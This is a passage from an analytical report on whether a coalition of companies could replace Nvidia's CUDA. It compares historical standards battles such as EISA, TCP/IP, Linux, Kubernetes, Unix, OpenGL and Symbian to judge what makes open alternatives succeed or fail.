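China's case concerns Nvidia's takeover of Mellanox, a networking company. In September 2025 China's market regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions attached to the deal. The finding gives Beijing leverage over Nvidia, but it would not by itself give anyone the right to copy CUDA.

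An authority that found an abuse could order Nvidia to drop the translation clause or to document its interfaces for competitors. In 2004, the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors such documentation for software that connects office computers to servers. Microsoft did not fully comply until 2007. Nvidia would release about three generations of chips in that time, so the order would have to cover future interfaces to be of much use.

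### Huang's case and the critics

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, and the company reinstated him on November 23 (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*). Lambert, writing between the two events, called Nvidia's operations extremely dependent on him. If so, Nvidia's speed and willingness to make long bets may depend on one person, a risk to which a consortium is less exposed.

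Huang presents Nvidia's position as a national advantage. In his December 3 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he argued that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He also defended open models, which he said help researchers examine and improve AI. The testimony didn't mention CUDA, but *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* (Ahmed, 2026), an article from the day before, links Huang's support for open models with keeping CUDA relevant.

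The economic reasoning is based on network effects. Developers abroad who can't buy Nvidia's chips may learn Huawei's CANN instead of CUDA, and the programs they write will make Huawei's Ascend chips more attractive to the next buyer. Earlier in the year, Huang had described Nvidia as "a platform company" at its developer conference, which had 450 sponsors and a thousand technical sessions, according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026).

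This is a reasonable argument for selling American chips abroad, but a weak one for CUDA in particular. AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are also American. A common layer that ran on all of them would also keep foreign developers on American technology, and give them more than one American supplier. Henriques similarly argues that Nvidia's lead in the chip industry is narrowing fast and that policymakers underestimate its domestic rivals.

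## When open coalitions won: PC hardware, TCP/IP, Linux and Kubernetes

Nvidia is not the first company to control a platform that its rivals and customers would prefer to share. Since the 1980s, open coalitions have broken or prevented such control in PC hardware, networking, server operating systems and cloud software. These cases differ a good deal, so it helps to put the same six questions to each:

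1. Who built the first working version?
2. Who paid for it?
3. Did existing programs and equipment still work?
4. Did a large buyer commit?
5. Did the incumbent have to join?
6. How fast could the group ship a product?

The questions follow from the economics of switching costs, buyers' expectations and shared funding.

### Compaq's copy of the IBM PC

IBM built its PC, launched in 1981, mostly from parts anyone could buy. The main exception was the BIOS, a small program, stored on a chip, that connected the operating system to the hardware. IBM held the copyright, so a rival needed its own BIOS that responded to every request exactly as IBM's did, or software written for the PC might crash.

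Compaq, a start-up founded by three managers from Texas Instruments, solved this with a "clean room". Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion* explains that one programmer read IBM's code and wrote down what each part did. A second programmer, who had never seen the code, wrote a new BIOS from that description. The job took nine months, and This Day in Tech History's *Attack of the Clones*, a popular account, puts the cost at $1 million. The Canion interview puts first-year sales at 53,000 machines and $111 million, while Computer History Museum's *Compaq Portable* puts them at more than $150 million.

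The Computer History Museum credits Columbia, not Compaq, with the first PC clone, which also had a clean-room BIOS. Phoenix Technologies then wrote one that it licensed to other companies, according to History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*. After that, a small manufacturer could build a clone without its own BIOS programmers. By the end of 1987, clone makers had sold 14.4 million PCs for $33 billion.

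Up to this point, a few firms had each built an adapter without a consortium, as AMD and Spectral Compute have done for CUDA. But two programmers could copy the BIOS because it was small and changed little, whereas CUDA includes hundreds of libraries that Nvidia keeps retuning for new chips.

### Nine companies against Micro Channel

In April 1987 IBM tried to regain control with a new line of computers, the PS/2. Many of them used Micro Channel, a new bus that carried data between add-on cards and the rest of the computer. It was faster than the bus in IBM's older AT, but cards made for the AT didn't fit.

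IBM also held patents on the new bus. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Will Pursue Back Fees for 'Clones' of PCs* (1988) reports that IBM wanted up to 5% of sales from anyone who cloned the PS/2, and 1% to 5% of a company's past sales of older clones. The second demand would have totaled $330 million to $1.65 billion on $33 billion of past sales. IBM could not have collected all of that, because Compaq and Tandy already had agreements to share patents with it, but small manufacturers with thin margins had reason to worry.

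Compaq designed a faster bus that still accepted the old cards. According to Lorek, Canion believed IBM's brand was too strong for Compaq to win a direct contest, so the company offered the design to its competitors. *The Man Who Beat IBM* (Edwards, 2025) reports that four days before the public announcement, the head of IBM's PC business offered Compaq privileged access to Micro Channel if it abandoned the other companies, but Canion refused.

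On September 13, 1988, nine PC makers announced the Extended Industry Standard Architecture, or EISA. The Los Angeles Times' *Alliance of 60 Firms Announces Plans to Develop New System* (1988) lists Intel and Microsoft among more than 50 other companies that endorsed it. IBM's share of the PC market had fallen from 41% in 1985 to 30% in 1987, and the nine together sold more PCs than IBM.

EISA kept the old cards working by giving each slot two sets of contacts, one above the other. An old card went halfway down and touched only the upper set, while an EISA card reached both. EISA's members also shared an implementation, which OpenCL's members did not. Thorson explains in *EISA Chip Sets Emerge for High-End PC Systems* that the EISA members agreed to build their first products around the same Intel chips so that cards would work in every brand of computer.

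Informed observers expected IBM to win. Dataquest's *PC Logic Chip Sets* (1989) judged that IBM held "the winning hand" and called EISA vaporware because nobody could buy an EISA machine yet. Dataquest also doubted that a group of competitors would stay together. It counted nearly 33 million MS-DOS PCs shipped since 1983, compared with 1.8 million Micro Channel machines, but didn't think buyers would care much about their old cards.

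The first EISA computers went on sale in late 1989, about a year after the announcement. In 1997, Microprocessor Report's *First Takes* concluded that EISA "eventually killed Micro Channel" and that IBM had not successfully created a PC standard since.

Few people bought EISA machines, though. Around 1990, 73% of the models from vendors that answered a trade survey still had the AT bus, while 4% had Micro Channel and 2% had EISA. Thorson wrote at the end of 1992 that EISA mainly suited file servers. EISA's greatest effect was to assure buyers that clones had a future. The coalition only had to persuade customers to keep buying clones, which is much easier than persuading them to adopt something new. Nvidia's rivals don't have that advantage, because Nvidia's new GPUs still run old CUDA programs.

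Compaq had 10.0% of the world PC market in 1995, ahead of IBM's 8.0%, according to Dataquest's *Worldwide PC Market Grew 24 Percent in 1995* (1996). But a shared standard also removed the main reason to pay extra for Compaq. In 1991, after profits had plummeted, the company dismissed Canion, according to the historian Marc Levinson's *Book Review* (2013) in the Wall Street Journal. AMD could face the same problem if it led a successful campaign to make accelerators interchangeable.

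### Intel supplies the successor

By the early 1990s, graphics cards needed a faster bus than the AT's. A consortium, the Video Electronics Standards Association (VESA), developed one called VL-Bus, and most of the industry assumed Intel would support it. Smith's *The Sneaky Standard* recounts how Intel pulled out two weeks before the planned announcement, in a letter saying support was "no longer in Intel's best interest". Intel had been working on its own bus, PCI, since about 1990.

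VL-Bus simply extended the connections on Intel's 486 processor, so manufacturers could adapt existing chips quickly. PCI put a controller between the processor and the cards. This took more work, but a PCI card didn't depend on one kind of processor. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) planned to use PCI with its own Alpha chips, which would let its low-volume computers use cards made for ordinary PCs.

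Intel let its competitors use PCI as well. In December 1992 Slater reported that anyone could buy the specification for $100, and that companies planning to make PCI products could join the supporting group for $2,500. IBM, Compaq, DEC and NCR were founding members with Intel, and AMD had won a seat on the steering committee. Slater thought VL-Bus would lead for a year or two but PCI had the stronger backers. According to Microprocessor Report, VL-Bus did dominate while the 486 was current, and PCI took over with Intel's next processor, the Pentium.

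So a consortium kept IBM from regaining control of the PC, but a single firm, Intel, supplied the old bus's lasting replacement, PCI. Intel could share PCI without hurting its main business because add-on cards were complements to its processors. It could also build PCI into the chips it sold with each new processor, whereas VESA had to wait for its members. The group that Intel started now owns the specification and had more than 740 members by 2002, according to Intel. Nvidia's graphics cards plug into PCI's successor, PCI Express.

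### TCP/IP and the official alternative

Computer makers in the 1970s and 1980s each had their own way of connecting machines. IBM introduced its Systems Network Architecture in 1974, and DEC had DECnet. A company with computers from both had trouble getting them to exchange data. Two open alternatives competed to solve this problem, and TCP/IP won over the one with official support.

British computer companies proposed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 1977, partly to open the market to competitors of IBM and the state telephone monopolies. IEEE Spectrum's history of the project, *OSI*, reports that dozens of delegates from ten countries attended the first full meeting in 1978, and that every proposal had to pass through four stages to become a standard.

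Telephone engineers among the delegates wanted the network to set up a path before sending any data, as it would for a phone call, while many computer scientists wanted it to route each packet of data separately. The committee included both options, which made the standard larger and more complicated. IBM took part throughout, and John Day, a member of the American delegation, recalled that its representatives intervened skilfully in other members' quarrels and "played them like a violin".

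TCP/IP came from a much smaller group. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design in 1974. A year later, the international telephone standards committee rejected a related proposal that Cerf had helped write. He then joined Kahn at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where they could develop the protocols with a few of the agency's contractors.

ARPA also funded a version of TCP/IP for Berkeley Unix, an operating system popular with universities, so many researchers received the protocols with their computers. The historian Janet Abbate writes in *Inventing the Internet* that a $20 million fund helped computer makers write versions for their own machines. On January 1, 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, the ARPANET, so its contractors had to change to TCP/IP to stay connected.

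The National Science Foundation (NSF) then extended TCP/IP far beyond the military. By 1987 it had funded two networks that used the protocols, CSNET and NSFNET, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). This public funding avoided the free-rider problem. *A Brief History of the Internet*, by Cerf, Kahn and other pioneers, puts the cost of the NSFNET programme at $200 million between 1986 and 1995.

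Governments still backed OSI. In 1988 the US Commerce Department required it in all computers that federal agencies bought after August 1990. But OSI products were expensive and slow to appear, and a company had to buy paper copies of the standards from ISO before it could implement them. An engineer at IBM France told IEEE Spectrum that TCP/IP was free and "you just have to load" it. At a European conference in 1989, an OSI supporter received a standing ovation for a talk titled "Is OSI Too Late?" The US government dropped its requirement in 1995, by which time TCP/IP was the usual choice for connecting different companies' computers.

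The US government twice ordered people to adopt a protocol, with very different results. ARPA succeeded because the software already worked and ARPA owned the network that people wanted to use. The Commerce Department told agencies to buy products that barely existed, when a cheaper alternative was available. A rule from Beijing requiring a common software platform in public contracts would probably work only if Chinese chip companies already had good implementations to offer.

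Some participants think IEEE Spectrum's account overemphasizes OSI's committees. In a mailing-list reply to the article, Chiappa (2013) argued that TCP/IP's head start in users was "a Big Deal" because of network effects. The two explanations are hard to separate, since OSI's slow procedures gave TCP/IP much of that head start. American spending on computer communications also grew from $46 million in 1970 to $4.9 billion in 1988, so a large share of customers had no old network to replace.

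TCP/IP's supporters also had committees that could get into trouble. In 1992, the internet's engineers revolted when some of their leaders recommended a protocol from OSI. IEEE Spectrum attributes the revolt to prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), who held a leadership post at the time, disagrees. He thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance and that people were angry because the leaders had chosen it before the evaluation was finished.

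A computer could run TCP/IP alongside its maker's own protocols, so users could switch gradually. A new accelerator, by contrast, is of little use until it runs every kernel a model needs.

### Linux on servers

In the 1990s, most large companies ran their important servers on Unix, but Sun, Hewlett-Packard (HP) and IBM each sold a different version for computers with their own processors. ServerWatch's *IDC Server Stats Show a Market in Decline, IBM in the Lead* reports that at the end of 2001, IBM had 26.9% of the Unix market, Sun 26.8% and HP 25%. The vendors had formed alliances to unify Unix, with little success.

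Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, published the first version of Linux in 1991. It behaved much like Unix, so programmers could often recompile Unix software for it with modest changes. It also ran on ordinary PCs, which many companies made and which cost far less than Unix vendors' machines. Businesses first used it mainly for web servers and other small jobs, and gave it more demanding work as it improved.

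*Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1999) covers thirty years of the industry and finds that new platforms usually started out serving new kinds of customer and only later challenged the established ones. If accelerators follow the same course, a rival to CUDA is more likely to grow first in a use where few people have existing CUDA code.

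Linux's licence helped competitors work together. Since 1992 the kernel, the core of the system, has used the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone may use, change or sell the software, but a company that distributes a modified version must offer its source code under the same terms. If IBM improves Linux, HP can't build on that work, sell the result and keep its own changes secret. The GPL doesn't force anyone to contribute, however, so it solves only part of the free-rider problem.

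Most of the shared software for accelerators, including Triton, has looser licences than the GPL and allows private versions. Even the GPL wouldn't require a company to share its changes if it ran the modified software only on its own servers, because that isn't distribution. Cloud companies and AI laboratories use much of their accelerator software this way.

IBM gave Linux its most famous endorsement when it promised to spend $1 billion on it in 2001. Shankland (2002) reports that IBM spent the money on making Linux run on all its servers, adapting its other software, training consultants and buying newspaper advertisements. A senior IBM executive said sales had recovered most of it within a year. *IBM and Linux* quotes two analysts who pointed out that the $1 billion covered a whole division, which also worked on AIX, IBM's own Unix.

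Even allowing for that, IBM's commitment was large compared with its Linux business. Linux machines brought in about $350 million, or 2.5% of IBM's server revenue, according to DQ India. IBM was only third in small Linux servers, behind Compaq and Dell. eWeek's *Linux Brings In $1 Billion in Revenue for IBM* reports that by 2002 the company had $1 billion in revenue from Linux-related hardware, software and services, and that 67 of its software products ran on Linux. IBM was endangering AIX, but the research firm IDC estimated AIX's revenue at only $257 million in 1999. IBM earned much more from the servers, software and services it could sell with either AIX or Linux.

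Adoption figures show a slower change than the publicity suggested. According to IDC data in an IBM paper, Unix shipments fell by 25% in 2001 and revenue by almost 17%. But shipments of paid Linux server licences rose by only 0.9% in the same data, so a general slump in technology spending probably explains much of Unix's fall. IDC's licence count left out the many people who installed Linux without paying. By the third quarter of 2004, Linux servers were bringing in more than $1 billion a quarter, according to IDC. Since November 2017, all 500 of the world's fastest listed supercomputers have run Linux.

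Linux's funding has become unusually broad. The Linux Foundation's 2017 report on kernel development counted contributions from more than 1,400 companies since 2005, and the largest corporate contributor, Intel, made only about 13% of the latest changes. By contrast, Intel still seems to do most of the work on the UXL Foundation's libraries. Linux has far more paying users, and a company that fixes a fault affecting its own servers gains little by keeping the fix private, since it would then have to reapply it to every new version.

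Linux's developers could also rely on cheap servers that shared one instruction set, even though many companies made them. Each accelerator company's chips have their own instruction set and need separately tuned compute kernels.

### Kubernetes and Amazon

A container packages a program with the files it needs, so it runs the same way on different machines. A large website may use thousands of containers, and an orchestrator assigns each one to a machine, restarts any that fail and adds more when traffic rises. Google had used such a system internally for about a decade when it released a new one, Kubernetes, as open source in 2014.

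Google (2015) announced Kubernetes 1.0 on July 21, 2015, with code from over 400 contributors, and said it planned to hand the project to a new body under the Linux Foundation. TechCrunch's *As Kubernetes Hits 1.0, Google Donates Technology* (2015) lists the founding partners of this Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), including suppliers such as IBM, Intel and Red Hat, and large users such as eBay, Goldman Sachs and Twitter. Docker and Mesosphere, which had competing orchestrators, also joined. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Accepts Kubernetes as First Hosted Project* (2016) confirmed that the foundation would take over the project's intellectual property. The code has an Apache 2.0 licence.

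Google had a commercial reason to share Kubernetes. Gartner estimated that Amazon had 51.8% of the cloud infrastructure market in 2017 and Google had 3.3%. Amazon offered its own orchestrator, ECS, and customers who built everything around it would find it harder to leave. If they used Kubernetes, they could move their containers to Google more easily. Business Insider's *Google spearheads an industry group to help developers build web apps* noted that neither Amazon nor Microsoft was among the group's first members.

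Kubernetes could spread on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, without Amazon's help, because customers could install it themselves on machines they rented there, and many did. AWS cited a CNCF survey in which 57% of respondents ran Kubernetes on its machines, and said customers were asking it to manage the software for them. CNCF's *AWS Formalizes Collaboration with the Foundation* (2017) cites an earlier survey in which 63% ran containers of any kind on AWS, up from 44% a year before. People who answer CNCF's surveys are probably keener on its software than most. In a separate survey of 491 IT professionals, reported in RCR Wireless' *AWS embraces Kubernetes with elastic container service*, 43% used Kubernetes and 32% used it as their main orchestrator.

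When Amazon joined the foundation in August 2017, the members already included "the rest of the cloud universe", as Darrow (2017) put it in *Amazon Joins Google, Goldman Sachs, and Twitter in This Cloud Foundation*. In November Amazon (2017) announced its own managed Kubernetes service, EKS, which it would sell alongside ECS. Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, said that no orchestrator had been widely accepted when Amazon launched ECS, according to CRN's *AWS Managed Kubernetes Service Now Available*. "We are not forking Kubernetes," an Amazon executive said in the Linux Foundation's *Adrian Cockcroft on the Convergence of Cloud Native Computing and AWS*.

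In November 2017 the foundation also began to certify products that passed a conformance test, starting with 32. The tests need a lot of computers, and in 2018 Google gave $9 million in cloud credits to pay for these and other running costs. A similar gift could be valuable to an accelerator project, since AMD has been short of machines for testing ROCm.

Amazon gave up control of the interface but kept its lead in the cloud. It has since contributed to Kubernetes and added its own services on top. AWS (2026) describes Karpenter, a tool Amazon donated for adding and removing machines, and EKS Auto Mode, a paid service that builds on the same ideas. Kubernetes made containers easier to move, but a customer who also uses Amazon's databases still has a lot to rewrite before leaving.

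Customers who chose Kubernetes could still rent Amazon's machines, so Amazon kept their business, whereas Nvidia loses a sale when a customer uses another company's accelerator.

### What the winners had in common

The table lists the answers to the six questions for each coalition. Times in the last row start from the announcement of EISA, the publication of the TCP/IP design, and the first public releases of Linux and Kubernetes.

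| | EISA | TCP/IP | Linux | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First working version | Compaq's design, with Intel's chips | ARPA and its contractors | Torvalds and volunteers | Google |
| Main source of money | PC makers and Intel | US government | Volunteers, later many companies | Google, later other members too |
| Existing programs and equipment | Old cards worked | Old protocols could run alongside | Many Unix programs worked after recompiling | Containers worked, but their management had to change |
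| Large early buyer | None | US Defense Department | None | Google's own cloud, with large users as members |
| Incumbent needed | No | No | No | No |
| Time to a usable release | About 1 year | 9 years to the ARPANET switch | 2½ years to version 1.0 | About 1 year to version 1.0 |

In all four cases, one company or a small group had a design or working code before most of the coalition joined, and none needed the incumbent's consent. Speed seems to have mattered less than either condition, since TCP/IP took nine years to reach the ARPANET's switchover. ARPA could wait because it didn't need to make a profit, much as Nvidia's gaming business let it wait for CUDA to pay off.

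### The problem with famous successes

These four cases are famous because they succeeded, which makes them a poor sample for judging a new coalition's chances. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 coalitions challenge an incumbent. Forty start with working code, and eight of those win. The ten without code all lose. Someone who studied only the winners would find that all eight started with working code, but would miss the 32 others, 80% of those that started with code, that lost.

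A coalition also failed in the PC industry, only three years after EISA. In April 1991 a group that again included Compaq and Microsoft announced the Advanced Computing Environment (ACE), a design for personal computers with either Intel's processors or faster ones from MIPS. Microprocessor Report called ACE potentially the most important development in personal computers since the Macintosh. Intel responded by speeding up work on the Pentium and telling the industry that it would arrive only a few months after the new MIPS chip. ACE collapsed largely because of that promise, although the Pentium actually arrived more than a year after the MIPS chip.

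ACE had several of the winners' advantages, including working chips and well-known members. But programs compiled for Intel's processors couldn't run directly on a MIPS chip, whereas EISA machines ran the old software and accepted the old cards. One comparison can't prove that this decided the outcome, especially as Intel responded to ACE more quickly and cleverly than IBM did to EISA. The comparison does suggest that a consortium for accelerators should worry more about running existing CUDA programs than about how many companies join.

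## When open coalitions lost: Unix, OpenGL and Symbian

Like ACE, other open coalitions lost despite having good technology and famous members. Groups of companies failed to unify Unix, to keep PC games on the graphics interface OpenGL, and to hold the phone market with Symbian. People usually blame slow committees for such defeats, but the members may also have had conflicting interests, the incumbent may have had a better product, or the market may have changed too much for any form of governance to help. The six questions used to examine the winners help to separate these explanations.

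### Two consortia for one Unix

*Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization* (Saloner, 1988) reports 600,000 Unix installations at the end of 1987, 256,000 of them less than a year old. AT&T owned Unix, and other companies licensed it and sold their own versions. Then AT&T agreed to develop the next version with Sun, and Sun's competitors feared that Sun would always get new features first.

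In May 1988 seven companies, including IBM, DEC and Hewlett-Packard, set up the Open Software Foundation (OSF) to develop a Unix that AT&T didn't control. The trade news service Tech Monitor suspected that OSF was a huge bluff to make AT&T negotiate. Each sponsor pledged $13.5 million over three years, and two more sponsors brought the total to $121.5 million. That is about $40 million a year, more than 100 times what the UXL Foundation might collect in fees, even before adjusting for inflation. In October AT&T, Sun and their allies formed a rival group, which became Unix International. Each side eventually had about 200 members (Salus, 2015, *Dueling UNIXes and the UNIX Wars*).

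OSF's founders tried to avoid the usual problems of standards committees. OSF would license working code instead of only publishing a specification. Companies would submit their technology, and OSF's own staff would choose the best without waiting for everyone to agree. Saloner, whose research OSF helped to fund, saw advantages in this plan but also a weakness. The largest sponsors earned much of their money from proprietary systems and would probably have preferred no open-systems movement at all. They joined because staying out looked worse, and a sponsor could go back to its own products if OSF's staff decided against it.

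The sponsors' later behaviour fits this warning. In September 1988 the Open Software Foundation (1988) promised an operating system within 15 to 21 months, based on IBM's version of Unix. It then switched to a core from Carnegie Mellon University and missed the deadline. Farrow, in *The Debut of a New UNIX*, wrote that readers would have to look hard to tell the finished system, OSF/1, from AT&T's Unix, and that only DEC seemed interested in shipping it soon. Hewlett-Packard had promised it for one of four workstation lines, and IBM had set no date.

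OSF did better with Motif, a set of windows, menus and buttons that even Sun adopted. Motif worked on top of any Unix, so a company could use it and still sell its own operating system. OSF had enough money to build shared software, but its sponsors wouldn't adopt that software if it meant giving up their own products.

### Windows NT and cheap Intel servers

Microsoft released Windows NT in 1993. It ran many existing Windows programs and worked on servers from many manufacturers. Gordon Bell, who had led the development of DEC's VAX computers, thought the Unix companies couldn't match this while each maintained a separate system. In *Prospects for Unix in a Standards World* (1995), Bell estimated that 75 suppliers employed about 10,000 programmers on their versions of Unix, costing more than $1.4 billion a year, while Microsoft's entire research and development budget was $700 million. He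 thought one common Unix for every kind of processor would cost about $400 million.

Software companies also had to adapt and support their products for each version. Bell illustrated the result with a magazine's comparison of two database systems that performed about equally well:

| | Oracle on SCO Unix | Microsoft on Windows NT |
|---|---|---|
| Database software | $105,240 | $7,026 |
| Operating system | $3,446 | $548 |
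| Additional network software | $5,950 | None listed |
| Compaq server | $44,255 | $31,846 |
| Total | $158,891 | $39,420 |

The operating system accounts for only $2,898 of the $119,471 difference. Bell believed that a database company could cut its prices by a factor of 2.5 if it had to support only one platform. Even then, Oracle's software would have cost about $42,000, six times as much as Microsoft's. Duplicated work on Unix can therefore explain part of the gap, but Microsoft was also selling its database very cheaply. Bell sat on the boards of both Microsoft and Sun, so his loyalties were divided.

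NT soon brought the Unix companies together. In March 1993, four months before NT's release, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, SCO, Sun, Univel and USL promised common software across their systems in *Unix Leaders Announce Common Open Software Environment* (1993). Tech Monitor noted that the same suppliers had ignored customers' pleas for a common Unix until a rival threatened to take those customers. Unix International closed, and *Leading Vendors Unify to Accelerate Open Systems* lists members of both camps in a single new organisation in March 1994. The two camps had taken nearly six years to unite, and each company still kept its own Unix.

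NT took much longer to win than many people expected. In 1992, industry sources predicted that it would have 37% of the operating-system market by 1996, but in 1995 it had 1% (Halfhill, *Market Forces*, 1996). NT Server sold 1.56 million licences in 1998, twice as many as all versions of Unix combined, according to IDC figures cited by Microsoft (1999). But Unix servers cost far more, so annual spending on Windows servers didn't pass spending on Unix servers until 2005, when the totals were $17.7 billion and $17.5 billion (Redmond Channel Partner, *Windows Servers Catching Up with Unix*, 2006).

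The success of Linux shows that NT and cheap Intel servers didn't doom every Unix-like system. Linux servers brought in $5.7 billion in 2005, and an analyst quoted by LinuxInsider said that Linux had taken more of the market from Unix than from Windows. There was clearly demand for a common Unix-like system on cheap servers, but the Unix companies didn't supply one because it would have made their own expensive hardware easier to replace.

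Their choice may have been sensible for a while. Revenue from smaller Unix servers grew by 22% in 1996, to $11.1 billion. A coalition's members can do well while it fails, which makes them harder to persuade to cooperate in time.

### ACE without a common system

ACE had 21 members at its launch in 1991, according to Tech Monitor's *The 21-strong ACE Consortium's new hardware standard is overshadowed by politics*. Some had directly opposed interests, as The Chip Letter's *The RISC Wars Part 2* points out. Microsoft and the Santa Cruz Operation (SCO) sold competing operating systems. Compaq was one of the largest makers of Intel-based PCs, while the processor company MIPS wanted to replace Intel.

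ACE's members couldn't agree on the order in which a computer should store the bytes of a number. The number 1 in four bytes can be stored as 1, 0, 0, 0 or as 0, 0, 0, 1, and a program that assumes the wrong order reads it as 16,777,216. ACE had planned to use Intel's order everywhere so that computers could share data, but a group of members kept a version of Unix that used the opposite order. DEC then replaced SCO's Unix with its own. Microprocessor Report's *Compaq, SCO Drop ACE Plans* (1992) judged the resulting collection of Unixes no more cohesive than it would have been without ACE.

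Compaq left ACE in April 1992 after its quarterly profit fell 60% to $45 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Crosswinds Still Buffet Computer Industry in U.S.* (1992). SCO soon followed and said Intel had caught up with the performance ACE promised, Tech Monitor reported. DEC was moving to its own Alpha processor. The remaining participants stopped meeting and were getting their money back, according to a later Tech Monitor report.

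Better cooperation probably wouldn't have saved ACE. Windows NT gave buyers a single operating system from a determined company on MIPS, Alpha and PowerPC processors, and DEC supplied a program that translated Intel applications for Alpha. Few people bought these machines as alternatives to ordinary PCs, and Microsoft ended support for all three processors by 1999. Intel's chips were improving fast and sold in far greater numbers, which kept them cheap. A translator for old programs therefore isn't enough to attract buyers if the new chip has little advantage in price or speed.

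### OpenGL's lead

OpenGL is the closest technical parallel to an open alternative to CUDA, because programs use it to send work to GPUs made by many companies. Silicon Graphics (SGI), which made graphics workstations, released it in 1992 and gave control of later versions to an Architecture Review Board. In a joint announcement with SGI, Microsoft (1997) said it was one of the board's eight member companies.

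Microsoft introduced Direct3D for Windows games in 1996. Many programmers preferred OpenGL, and the accelerated version of the popular game *Quake* used it. The chip company 3dfx wrote a partial version of OpenGL mainly to run *Quake*. But Microsoft controlled the operating system. In the OpenGL ARB's *ARB Meeting Notes* (1996), a participant speaking for Microsoft objects to other companies replacing Microsoft's OpenGL file in Windows and says Microsoft wouldn't support computers with a replaced file.

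In December 1997 Microsoft and SGI agreed to build a joint successor called Fahrenheit. Microsoft scheduled the high-level part, which would keep track of the objects in a scene, for release on both Windows and SGI's Unix in early 1999. The low-level part would follow in 2000 for Windows only, so SGI was helping to design an interface that its own Unix workstations wouldn't have.

The partners' interests soon diverged further. SGI began to support Linux, but Jones, in Tech Monitor, quotes a source who said that Microsoft didn't want Fahrenheit there. Hewlett-Packard, the third partner, had no plans to put Fahrenheit on its own Unix unless customers demanded it. Only the high-level part of Fahrenheit came out, and its owners soon dropped it. SGI had probably lost time it could have spent on OpenGL.

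Microsoft improved Direct3D quickly. It consulted the chip companies and then decided which features each version would contain. Chip companies relied on extensions to OpenGL, as they later did with OpenCL, so programmers often had to write separate code for each company's version. In December 2002 Direct3D gained a C-like language for shaders, the small programs that calculate effects such as lighting. OpenGL didn't include one in its core until September 2004. Microsoft had left the board in 2003, and most major PC games came to use Direct3D alone.

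Direct3D was Microsoft's proprietary graphics interface, and it made graphics chips interchangeable. A player could replace an Nvidia card with one from ATI, later part of AMD, and run the same games. Microsoft sold Windows but no graphics chips, so it benefited when the chip companies competed. Direct3D therefore did for graphics on Windows much of what a commodity alternative to CUDA would do for accelerators, though one firm controlled it. Games written for Direct3D didn't run on other operating systems, which put those systems at a disadvantage.

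### The OpenGL 3.0 dispute

Khronos took over OpenGL in 2006, and its members planned a thorough redesign. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenGL 3 & DirectX 11*, the new version would drop obsolete functions and keep a small modern set, with a final specification due in September 2007. After reporting in Khronos' *OpenGL 3 Updates* that it had met five times a week for two months and was still changing the design, the board said almost nothing for months.

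Khronos released OpenGL 3.0 in August 2008 without most of the planned redesign. Developers complained angrily in online forums, and Tom's Hardware thought the result looked more like version 2.2. A graphics programmer complained in *OpenGL 3* (aras-p.info, 2008) that Khronos had seriously mishandled its communication and that the new version wasn't what it had promised.

In Khronos' *The ARB announced OpenGL 3.0 and GLSL 1.30 today*, the board said it had spent almost two years on the redesign and still hoped to use some of the ideas. It also defended adding new functions for older hardware, saying that software companies could then offer upgrades to their existing customers. That mattered to the makers of engineering software, who had a lot of old OpenGL code. Game developers had less old code to protect and wanted a simpler, faster interface. A single owner would have faced the same conflict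 between users, but could have settled it sooner.

### Vulkan's partial recovery

OpenGL's successor, Vulkan, began as Mantle, an AMD interface developed with the game studio DICE and introduced in 2013. Mantle reduced the CPU work a driver does each time a game sends a drawing command to the GPU.

Suppose a game shows 60 frames a second, which leaves 16.7 milliseconds for each frame. One CPU core can issue about 1,670 drawing commands per frame if each takes 10 microseconds of CPU time, and about 16,700 if each takes 1 microsecond. Mantle also let several cores prepare commands at once. In return, programmers had to manage memory and timing that an OpenGL driver would have handled.

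Mantle ran only on AMD's GPUs, so few studios adopted it. AMD then gave the design to Khronos, whose members turned it into Vulkan and released it in February 2016. Nvidia and Intel had little reason to support an interface that AMD owned, so AMD couldn't have gained their support alone, but they supported Vulkan from the start because it came from a consortium. The game company Valve paid for developer tools, and Khronos published its conformance tests as open source.

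Vulkan succeeded on systems whose owners needed one interface for chips from many companies. Google made it Android's main low-level graphics interface, and it is also widely used on Linux. Valve's Steam Deck, a handheld computer that runs Linux, can play many Windows games because its software translates their Direct3D commands into Vulkan.

Apple and Microsoft didn't need Vulkan. Apple already had Metal, which it can develop together with its hardware. Microsoft released Direct3D 12 in 2015 with improvements similar to Vulkan's, and games written for it help sell Windows and the Xbox. Developers can still run Vulkan programs on Apple's devices through MoltenVK, a translator, but Khronos ended its work on MoltenVK in October 2026 and left it to volunteers and other contributors.

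Most large Windows games still use Direct3D, although Vulkan also runs on Windows and lacks OpenGL's old design. A slow committee therefore explains only part of OpenGL's defeat. Once Direct3D was good and nearly every player had Windows, a studio gained little by switching. In 2024, however, Microsoft announced that future versions of Direct3D would adopt Khronos's intermediate representation, SPIR-V, for shaders.

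### Symbian loses a market it led

Symbian started as the leader. The handheld-computer company Psion formed it in 1998 with Nokia, Ericsson and Motorola to develop Psion's operating system for phones. The research firm Gartner estimated that Symbian phones made up 63.5% of smartphone sales in 2007.

The phone companies shared Symbian's core but not its user interface. Nokia had S60, Sony Ericsson and Motorola used UIQ, and the Japanese operator NTT DoCoMo had its own. An application written for one usually needed changes to run on the others. In June 2008 Nokia offered about €264 million for the 52% of Symbian it didn't own and promised to combine these interfaces and make the code open source. Ten companies, including Samsung, Vodafone and AT&T, founded the Symbian Foundation to manage the combined platform.

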